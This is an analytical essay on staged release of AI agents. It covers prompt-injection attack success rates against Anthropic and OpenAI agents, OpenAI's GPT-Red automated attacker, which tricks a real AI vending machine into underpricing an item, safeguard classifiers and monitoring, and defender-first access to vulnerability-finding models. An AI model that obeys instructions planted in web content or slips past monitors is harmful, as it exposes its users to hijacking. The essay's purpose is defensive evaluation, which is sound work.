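In November 2025, Anthropic extended the agent to all subscribers on its Max plan and published results from a harder test, in which an automated attacker got 100 attempts in each environment and could adapt. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded:

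| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The table separates the effect of the model from that of the safeguards. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 under the original safeguards cuts the rate from 10.7% to 7.6%, while keeping Sonnet 4 and improving the safeguards cuts it to 2.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the safeguards, mainly better classifiers, which scan what the agent reads for hidden instructions.

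Anthropic had planned to use the pilot to improve its classifiers, and it may have done so. But in November it described training on simulated web content, better classifiers and constant attacks by its own security staff, and did not mention any attack first seen in the pilot. It also said human testers were consistently better than automated ones at finding creative attacks.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from 2026, brings the figures up to date. On the original test, no attack succeeded against the newer models Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired it. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional testers:

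| Model | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 | Current | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Current | 0.3% |

The second row is the most informative. In November 2025, the improved safeguards stopped over 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5. The best safeguards from that month stopped only about 5% of the newer attacks. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in other ways, including how Anthropic ran the model and graded the results. But it strongly suggests that the old safeguards worked mainly by recognizing the old attacks. A user who took the 1.4% from November as the risk from a skilled attacker would have greatly underestimated that risk.

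The third row gives more support to the idea of hardening. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.5 against the same strong attacks, with no safeguards on either. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, since Anthropic trains its models on attacks from outside testers and Opus 5 may have seen similar ones. The zeros for current safeguards should also be treated with caution, because the November safeguards looked good too until somebody wrote better attacks. Another Anthropic page reports a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic measured that with a combination of techniques it already knew worked.

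Anthropic says the attacks it trains on come from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. It does not say how many came from each source, so attacks found in real use may have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

### GPT-Red and the 97.13%

OpenAI has been clearer about where its improvement came from. In December 2025, it credited automated testing with finding attacks on its browser agent before criminals could use them (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*). The current version of the automated attacker used in this testing is GPT-Red.

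OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail, for example by getting it to follow an instruction hidden in a web page. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and still completing their original task, so they couldn't earn it by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to produce attacks for training GPT-5.6, and had done the same with weaker predecessors for each model since GPT-5.3.

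OpenAI also had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in its own copy of an arena from an earlier public competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. This seems to contradict Anthropic's statement eight months earlier that humans are better, but OpenAI had spent an enormous amount of computing power on GPT-Red in the meantime. The announcement doesn't say how many attempts each side made, and a difference in attempts could account for part of the gap.

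In another test, GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It got the machine to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and canceled another customer's order. An internal tester can therefore find flaws with real consequences in a working agent, without relying on criminals to expose them.

In the headline result, from October 2026, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resistance to indirect injection, where the instructions are in something the agent reads. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* cites OpenAI's system card for this score and says the test used GPT-Red. The table converts this and related scores to attack success rates. The GPT-5.6 figures are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the Astra figure and the outside test are from OpenAI's *GPT-6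 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | OpenAI's own test | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | |

OpenAI's more powerful Astra did better than GPT-6 Sol, scoring 99.79% a month earlier. Luna appears to have become worse between versions, although OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Luna was substantially more resistant than its predecessor. Either the October version was weaker or the test had become harder. In both cases, small differences between scores from different months mean little. TechRepublic points out that these rates don't measure the chance of a real breach, which depends on what attackers try and what the agent has permission to do.

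The right-hand column is the best check on whether training against GPT-Red also protects against other attackers. Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its contests in early 2026 and tried them on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The success rate fell about 18-fold from Sol to Astra on OpenAI's own test, but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's rates are based on 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the single-attempt rate would have fallen by a similar factor, from about 2.1% to 0.6%.

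So the improvement carries over to attacks from other people, but much of it is specific to the attacker OpenAI trained against. Even the outside test may overstate Astra's robustness, because Gray Swan collected the attacks months before Astra's release and nobody had adapted them to Astra.

OpenAI's measured gains came mostly from internal automated testing. Anthropic's first fall in attack success came from internal work before the pilot. Later falls came from better classifiers and training, whose sources Anthropic lists only in general terms. Public contests supplied many of the attacks used to test how far OpenAI's gains generalize. No published case clearly shows that an attack by real criminals led to a measured improvement in resistance.

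That doesn't prove real attacks are useless, because neither company has published the figures needed to tell. They could do so without revealing any attack. For each attack in its training collection, a company could record who found it first and whether it still worked on the current model. It could then report how many of the attacks seen in real use no internal tester or contest participant had found. If there were many, companies would be learning something from early exposure that they can't learn from private testing.

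## Giving defenders access first

Defender-first access gives people who secure software time to fix it before the public gets the model. Private testing can make the agent itself harder to attack, but it doesn't protect a bank or hospital whose software someone attacks with the agent's help.

Giving defenders access first works only if they find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before attackers have a similar ability. Suppose finding and confirming a flaw takes two weeks, writing the patch takes two more, and half of the remaining unpatched systems install it every 43 days. About 60% of systems would still be vulnerable 60 days after defenders got the model, and about 9% after 180 days. A two-month head start therefore helps mainly with software that updates quickly, such as browsers and services that run on the vendor's own servers.

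The main test so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes it as a "differential access program", the usual term for shaping access to a model so that defenders benefit more than attackers.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to organizations that support open-source software.

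The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, the security-focused operating system, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, also reports that the model outperformed earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

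Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows what the project was meant to achieve. According to a progress report of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's public model from February. Unlike most defenders, Mozilla could find a flaw, write the patch and send it to users without waiting for anyone else.

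On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. On June 9, it released two versions of a newer model, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker model.

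The public got a model of this class 63 days after the project launched, but without its full hacking ability, as long as the safeguards held. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a permanent verification program with three levels of access.

### What happened to disclosures

The most thorough study of the project is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), by an economist at Queen Mary University of London. It compares 13 firms with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) to 267 Chinese firms, which could never join because Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. The data cover the six months before and the six months after the launch.

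The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. If a Glasswing firm went from 30 disclosed flaws a month to 90 while a comparison firm went from 10 to 12, the first firm's count grew by a factor of 3 and the second's by a factor of 1.2. The method assumes that the Glasswing firm's count would also have grown by a factor of 1.2 without access, so it attributes the remaining factor of 3 / 1.2 = 2.5 to access.

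By this method, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws weren't mostly trivial. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms weren't clearing a backlog either.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. The percentages here are converted from Mosk's estimates:

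| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms | +119% |
| Chinese firms, with more weight on the biggest disclosers | +211% |
| Chinese firms, allowing separately for access to Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch one year earlier | −3% |

The last row is reassuring, because an effect a year before the launch would mean the method was picking up something other than the launch. The third and fourth rows matter more for staged release. Chinese firms had no access to any Anthropic model, so the 119% partly reflects the security benefit of ordinary public models as well as Mythos Preview. Adjusting for Opus 4.6 may overcorrect, because it counts March towards Opus even though some partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

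A company deciding whether to hold back a model wants to know how much early access helps firms that can already buy the best public models. The 40% figure is the closest measure of this, but it covers only two months after the launch and is statistically weak.

The data on who found the extra flaws also casts a little doubt on whether Mythos Preview caused the whole increase. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff before the launch and 32 after it, which fits that explanation well. But flaws reported by outsiders also rose, from 18 a month to 54. Some of those outsiders worked for other partners, but reports from individual researchers, who had only public tools, also tripled.

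Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese vendors. They were just as likely to stay active. These results are consistent with the tripling because most of the new reports came from people with no credits in 2024.

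If the established researchers really moved because the vendors had become better at finding their own flaws, firms without access benefited too. But the shift is small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw in Glasswing code every two years for researchers who mostly worked on it. Part of the decline may also have begun before the launch.

### Better model or more money?

Glasswing gave its partners a new model and a large budget at the same time. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tries to separate the effects of the two in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it.

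On exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some early comparisons rated the two models as equal, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

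The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 large organizations disclosed 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they disclosed 262% more. But these organizations were also spending much more on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools.

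Epoch AI concludes that earlier AI tools had already found the flaws in curl that Mythos Preview could find. Another possibility is that curl had very few flaws left. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaws.

Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and public models can already do much of that if someone pays for it. Attackers also need working exploits, which is where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of public models. A developer could therefore probably deliver much of Glasswing's benefit by paying defenders to use public models, while keeping exploit development restricted. Defenders would lose something under this approach, because exploits help them confirm that a flaw is real.

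### Fewer attacks, or just more flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. The most encouraging result in Mosk's study is that this share then fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms.

An invented example shows how both can be true:

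| | Flaws disclosed | Exploited within a month | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| After, if defenders only disclose more | 3,000 | 14 | 0.5% |
| After, if defenders prevent attacks | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |

In the second row, defenders have added 2,000 flaws that nobody was attacking to the total. The exploited share falls by two-thirds, but attackers have as many flaws to use as before. A fall in the share can come from this kind of dilution or from prevention, and telling them apart requires the number of exploited flaws. In Mosk's data, that number looks like the second row.

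The paper therefore doesn't show that early access prevented attacks, and Mosk acknowledges this. The abstract describes the result more favorably, stating that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". That is true of the extra flaws, but nobody knows whether attackers would ever have found them.

The study doesn't show that early access failed to prevent attacks either. Mosk estimates that flaws exploited within three months fell by about a third, but the margin of error runs from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. Before the project began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so any benefit would take time to appear. It is at least encouraging that attackers didn't exploit the extra flaws in noticeable numbers once these became public.

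The choice of firms limits all of these results. Anthropic picked the 13 firms, which are among the world's largest software producers and may have been about to invest in security anyway. Leaving out any one firm still gives an increase of at least about 100%, so the result doesn't depend on Google or Microsoft alone.

Besides differing in access, the Chinese firms are smaller than the Glasswing firms and must report flaws to a government ministry within two days. Only eight of their flaws in the main study window were known to have been exploited within three months, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms, so a few cases could change the comparison of attack rates. Attacks on Chinese products also take much longer to become known, a median of 175 days after disclosure.

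Mosk counts a flaw as fixed once the vendor releases a patch, and has no data on whether users installed it. Many users install patches slowly.

### Can maintainers keep up?

Finding flaws faster helps little if the people who fix them are already overworked. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

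Anthropic's own figures for open-source software on May 22 support the first complaint:

| Stage, for flaws rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and this serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked, so a row isn't always a subset of the one before it. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes Anthropic's figures for the same day for flaws of every severity. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, or 6%.

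Anthropic replies that most of the reports were recent, that maintainers normally get 90 days, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. These points are reasonable, but Anthropic also concedes that it was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Its two-week average for patching a serious flaw is probably too low if it counts only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

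Large vendors seem to cope better. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' reports to vendors, and found that Glasswing firms fixed the reported flaws as quickly as before. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But they cover only flaws that the vendors had fixed and disclosed, so they wouldn't show a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

There may well be a backlog of flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take 21 months. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic had about 50 partners at the time and the estimate covers only 13 firms. Companies also often fix flaws in their own online services without assigning a CVE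 number. Still, the comparison suggests that defenders were finding flaws much faster than they were fixing them.

One response is to pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them. Anthropic's donations fund some of this work, and many partners now use the model to write patches. Companies that fixed their own code did much better than volunteers, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A developer that plans to give defenders access first could also report only as many flaws as maintainers can handle, starting with the most serious.

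### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker to study how long defenders should have a model to themselves. The laboratory moves first and the others respond, which makes it a Stackelberg game.

The laboratory can release its new model to the defender and the attacker at once, give it to the defender a set number of weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both. Anyone without the new model uses the previous one.

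The defender and attacker then race over up to three flaws for 48 weeks. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each player tries one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the model they hold, except that shipping a tested patch always succeeds.

Once the patch ships, users install it on about another 11% of systems each week, so all systems are patched after nine weeks. In each week that the attacker uses a working exploit, the damage equals the share of systems still unpatched. For each policy, the laboratory adds up the defender's expected losses, plus a penalty for every week it holds the model back from the attacker, and picks the policy with the lowest total.

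The argument for giving defenders early access is that they have more steps to complete than attackers. A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, and adding the average times for all the steps gives an estimate of each side's total time. The table does this for one flaw, using the paper's rates for Claude Opus 4.6 as the old model and Mythos Preview as the new one. It leaves out attackers who work from the patch.

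| Who has the new model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after | Defender's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | −1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | −3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | +1.5 weeks |

Landolt and colleagues say that the gap in capability between attacker and defender matters more than the level. A better model makes the defender faster, but the defender gets ahead only if the attacker doesn't have the model too; when both have it, the defender falls further behind. In their full calculation, moving both sides from the oldest model, GPT-4o, to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses barely change.

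A defender with a 1.5-week lead is still exposed, because only about 17% of systems have the patch by the time the average attacker is ready. Early access reduces the damage mainly by allowing more time to install the patch.

When there are two flaws, the best policy for releasing Mythos Preview is to give defenders access 24 weeks before the public. The frequency of attacks is then 0.27, compared with 0.34 under immediate public release. Landolt and colleagues also varied the success rates at random, 150 times for each of four changes from one model to the next. Giving defenders access first was the best policy in 80% to 95% of these draws.

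### What the 95% depends on

Much of this result follows from the game's assumptions, so it shouldn't be read as a 95% chance that early access is right. In the game, an attacker who gets the model later can never do more damage than one who gets it now, so early access can't hurt the defender. Immediate release can be the better choice only if the laboratory loses more from the delay than the defender gains.

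Nobody knows the actual loss from delay. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 a week, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on one flaw that no system has patched. They chose a value for which a limited early-access window worked best in a trial version of the game. They report that early access stays optimal for Mythos Preview across the range of losses they examined, though the best length changes.

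The success rates are even weaker evidence, because they are a language model's estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert used published benchmarks to estimate how often five AI models would succeed at each step.

The random draws reflect how much the five characters disagreed. Since all five are the same model reading the same evidence, they could agree closely and still be wrong. If GPT-5.1 overestimates how quickly attackers write exploits, for example, all five estimates will be too high, and so will the center of the draws. Human experts can also share a bias, but they don't all have the same trained parameters.

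The attacker's supposed advantage depends on these estimates. By Landolt and colleagues' own rates, the defender finishes first with the two oldest models, although they say the attacker finishes first because its route is shorter. With GPT-4o on both sides, the attacker needs about 39 weeks on average and the defender about 35. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures are about 23 and 21. The attacker finishes first only with newer models, because the panel thinks models have improved especially fast at writing exploits. Epoch AI's benchmark results are consistent with that for Mythos Preview, but they don't measure how long real attackers and defenders take.

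The recommended length of early access is even less certain, because it rises from 12 weeks with one flaw to 24 with two, and real defenders face thousands. The game also assumes that every system is patched within nine weeks, but some stay unpatched for more than a year.

Two other assumptions favor early access. The game has a single defender, who always gets the model, and no rival laboratory that could give the attacker an equivalent. In practice, many defenders are left out, and rivals catch up. The paper makes a good argument for why a head start helps, but a company shouldn't use it to choose a release date.

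### Who counts as a defender

Giving defenders access first requires someone to choose which organizations get the model. Anthropic made that choice in April, and all its launch partners were American companies or foundations. This meant a private company decided whose software would be searched for vulnerabilities first, and some of its partners compete with firms it left out.

Developers could use published criteria to choose which defenders get access first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the project's new members as organizations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work.

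Proposals for differential access add a second criterion, whether the organization can keep the model secure. The two criteria can conflict. A skilled freelance researcher may protect nothing critical alone but help hundreds of projects, and a small water utility may be critical but have no security staff. A security firm could use the model on the utility's behalf. For the most dangerous models, the developer or a government could run the tests itself and share only the results. The same proposals favor open access for weaker models, because restricting them would mostly hinder defenders.

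Governments may also want to decide who gets access. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from both, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order followed no transparent process.

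Selected US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them on June 26, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A hospital abroad that relies on early access could therefore lose it suddenly, for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

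Organizations without access still benefit when they use software from those that have it. A bank outside the program gets the same Firefox fixes as one inside. But nobody searches the bank's own code unless the bank pays for the search, and after a public release attackers can search that code with the same model.

Leaving out whole countries is harder to defend on security grounds alone. Mosk compares Glasswing to an export control and points out that attackers take over Chinese-made routers and cameras in large numbers. They can use networks of these devices against anyone, including the program's members. But Chinese firms must report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so a flaw that Huawei found with Mythos could reach the Chinese state before any patch existed. A developer could reduce the harm of leaving these countries out by searching their products itself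 and reporting flaws to the manufacturers, but the manufacturers would still have to report those flaws to the government.

### How long the lead lasts

Giving more defenders access makes it more likely that one of them will leak it. If each organization has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is about 22% with 50 organizations and about 63% with 200. Anthropic can close a misused account because the model runs on its own or its cloud partners' servers, but it could not cut off an attacker who had stolen the model itself.

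A leaked list of unpatched flaws might be worse, because a thief would not need the model to find them. On May 22, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers, and its partners knew of many more. This risk is another reason for defenders not to find flaws much faster than they can fix them.

Even without leaks, other companies catch up. Thirty-seven days after the launch, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Harder tests later showed a bigger gap. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working exploit, Mosk cites scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model.

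Defenders' head start ends when attackers can get an equivalent model, which may mean an open-weight one. A rival that builds an equivalent but also restricts it doesn't end the head start. Mosk cites the AI Security Institute's finding that two leading Chinese models performed on cyber tasks like US models from four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had an equivalent between August and November 2026. The lag may have been longer, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead on exploits. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

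At the pace in the first example, if defenders start work on a flaw immediately, about 23% of systems are still unpatched after four months and about 5% after seven. If they start three months in, nearly every system is still unpatched at four months. Defenders should therefore do most of their searching for flaws early and spend the rest of the head start getting fixes installed. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the patches.

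## Designing the stages of a release

A release stage only helps if it suits the threat, so a developer has to choose what to hold back as well as for how long. For example, giving defenders a model first doesn't protect a user whose new agent opens a malicious email.

### Five things a developer can stage

| What the developer widens | Threat that a tight limit reduces | What gets past the limit |
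|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Use of the agent against other people | Instructions planted in web pages and emails |
| What the agent may do | Harm to a user whose agent an attacker has hijacked | Misuse that needs only the remaining abilities |
| Which outside content it reads | Prompt injection | A malicious customer |
| How many users it has | Total harm to users, and the attackers' reward | One customer who attacks outsiders |
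| Whether a person confirms actions | Payments, deletions and messages that are hard to undo | Actions the user approves without understanding them |

The first limit restrains people who want to use the agent for attacks, and the rest mostly protect its users. A ban on payments won't stop a customer from writing exploits with it. A cap on the number of users is also weak against misuse, since the PaperCut campaign needed only one operator.

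OpenAI separated access to GPT-6 Astra from access to its advanced hacking abilities when it released the model in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company therefore offered advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first, and planned to give more defenders access through a program called Daybreak Blue. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that the model itself went first to some cybersecurity customers and then to other paying customers, but not to people on the free or cheapest plans.

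Limiting the outside content an agent reads can make it much safer. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time when it posed as the user, compared with 3.77% when it hid instructions in material the agent read. The two tests used different attacks, so the 75-fold gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an agent that reads only its owner's messages is much safer than one that also reads strangers' messages.

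A confirmation step works only if a person is present to respond. If OpenAI's monitoring pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action. If a developer's own program is running the model, the task stops.

### What a quiet pilot can show

Suppose 1,000 people use a new agent for 30 days and nobody sees a successful attack. That is 30,000 user-days. If attacks succeed on a share *p* of user-days, the chance of seeing none is

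(1 − *p*)^30,000.

The chance of seeing no successful attacks is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 30,000, or one in 10,000. This is the 95% upper bound on *p*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one successful attack more than 95% of the time. But with 10 million daily users, a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 1,000 successful attacks a day.

Bringing the bound down to one attack a day would take 30 million user-days without an attack. The developer would need a million users for a month, or the original thousand for 82 years.

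The calculation also treats every user-day as an independent test. If the danger depends mainly on how each person sets up the agent, observing the same person for 30 days may reveal little more than observing them for one. The effective sample is then closer to 1,000 people, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 users, or 30,000 people out of 10 million.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because attackers have little reason to target only a thousand people. The pilot measures how often agents read a malicious instruction multiplied by how often they obey it. If one user-day in 10,000 includes such an instruction, the pilot's agents will have read three. If they resist all three, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%, so the developer will have learned almost nothing about how often such instructions work.

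Some attacks also go undetected. If the company notices only 5% of successful attacks, the bound is 20 times higher, at 20,000 a day. Anthropic's pilot of its browser agent had 1,000 users, so a month with no detected attacks could not have ruled out serious problems at full scale.

### Supplying the missing attacks

A developer can pay people to attack the agent, which measures the success rate without waiting for criminals to attack it. If 3,000 varied attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.1%. However, that bound applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried, and 3,000 versions of one ineffective attack provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

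The result also depends on how many times the attacker can try. In figures Anthropic published in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that reports a single attack success rate should therefore say how many attempts it allowed, since attackers can usually try again.

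Planted test attacks come closer to real use. With the users' agreement, the developer puts harmless instructions into content that pilot agents will read. For example, an email might contain an instruction to open a web address that the developer controls. Each visit counts as a successful attack, and the developer can check whether its monitoring detected the visit.

Suppose the developer plants 400 such instructions, the agents obey eight, and the monitoring flags four of those. The success rate is about 2%, and the monitoring seems to catch half of the successful ones. With only eight cases, though, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

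The wording needs to vary too. OpenAI describes an attack by outside researchers that worked 50% of the time in tests with one user request. A single planted copy of an attack like that would fail half the time and give the developer false confidence. Five independent copies would all fail only about 3% of the time.

Neither method shows when criminals will start attacking or what attacks they will invent. Planted attacks are still far more informative than a log that shows no attacks, though they may be easier to notice than real ones because the people who write them know what the monitoring looks for.

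### Dates and conditions

The simplest schedule widens access on fixed dates. Users and investors can check whether the developer kept to the schedule, and defenders know how long they have to patch. But access widens on each date even if the agent hasn't improved.

The alternative is to widen access only when the agent and its developer meet certain conditions. The thresholds below are illustrations:

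| Measure | Possible condition for widening | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Under 1% within 100 attempts by paid attackers who know the defenses | Developers can tune the defenses to the test |
| Time to detect | Staff notice 80% of planted attacks within a day | Real attacks may be harder to spot |
| Time to fix | Nine out of ten reported flaws fixed within a week | Developers can label a partial fix as complete |
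| Installations updated | 90% have the last security fix | Says nothing about flaws in the hosted part |
| Withdrawal | Staff have switched the feature off for every pilot user within an hour | Attackers keep whatever they have already stolen |

The installation condition automatically slows the release of products that update slowly. If the unpatched share halves every seven days, reaching 90% installation takes about 23 days. If it halves every 43 days, reaching 90% takes about 143 days.

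Developers should rehearse withdrawing a feature, because it may be hard to remove once other features depend on it. Staff should find out what happens to tasks under way and whether the agent's keys to outside accounts stop working. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's personal agents now have a screen where users can monitor, stop or redirect background tasks. This helps individual users who are paying attention, but the developer also needs a way to stop everyone's agents at once.

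The measurements can also set the size of the next stage. Let *r* be the share of user-days on which an agent reads a malicious instruction, *q* the chance that it obeys, *T* the number of days needed to detect and fix the problem, and *H* the number of successful attacks the developer will tolerate before the fix. The largest acceptable number of users is then

*N* = *H* / (*r* × *q* × *T*).

If *r* is one in 1,000, *q* is 2%, *T* is seven days and *H* is ten, *N* is about 71,000. Cutting the response time to one day raises *N* to 500,000. A developer that wants to grow faster can therefore improve its monitoring as well as make the model harder to fool. The weak point in this calculation is *r*, which usually rises with the number of users, so the developer should use a pessimistic value for the next stage instead of the value observed in the last one.

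Companies already put checks between stages. OpenAI released its research agent, deep research, first to subscribers on the expensive Pro plan, then did more human and automated testing for selected risks before widening access. For its business agent, Presence, OpenAI suggests testing each proposed change against the version in use and then approving a controlled rollout.

I think it is best to combine a minimum period for each stage with conditions the developer has written down beforehand. Some problems appear only after people have used an agent for weeks, but time alone proves little. Writing the conditions first matters because a company that has spent months on a product will be tempted to find its test results good enough.

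### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. In February 2019 it announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but released only a version with 124 million, citing worries about fake news and spam. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model on November 5.

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers on how convincing the models' text was and how well software could detect it. It published the results and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That finding has the same weakness as a quiet pilot, because somebody could have used the smaller models to write spam without anyone tracing it back to them.

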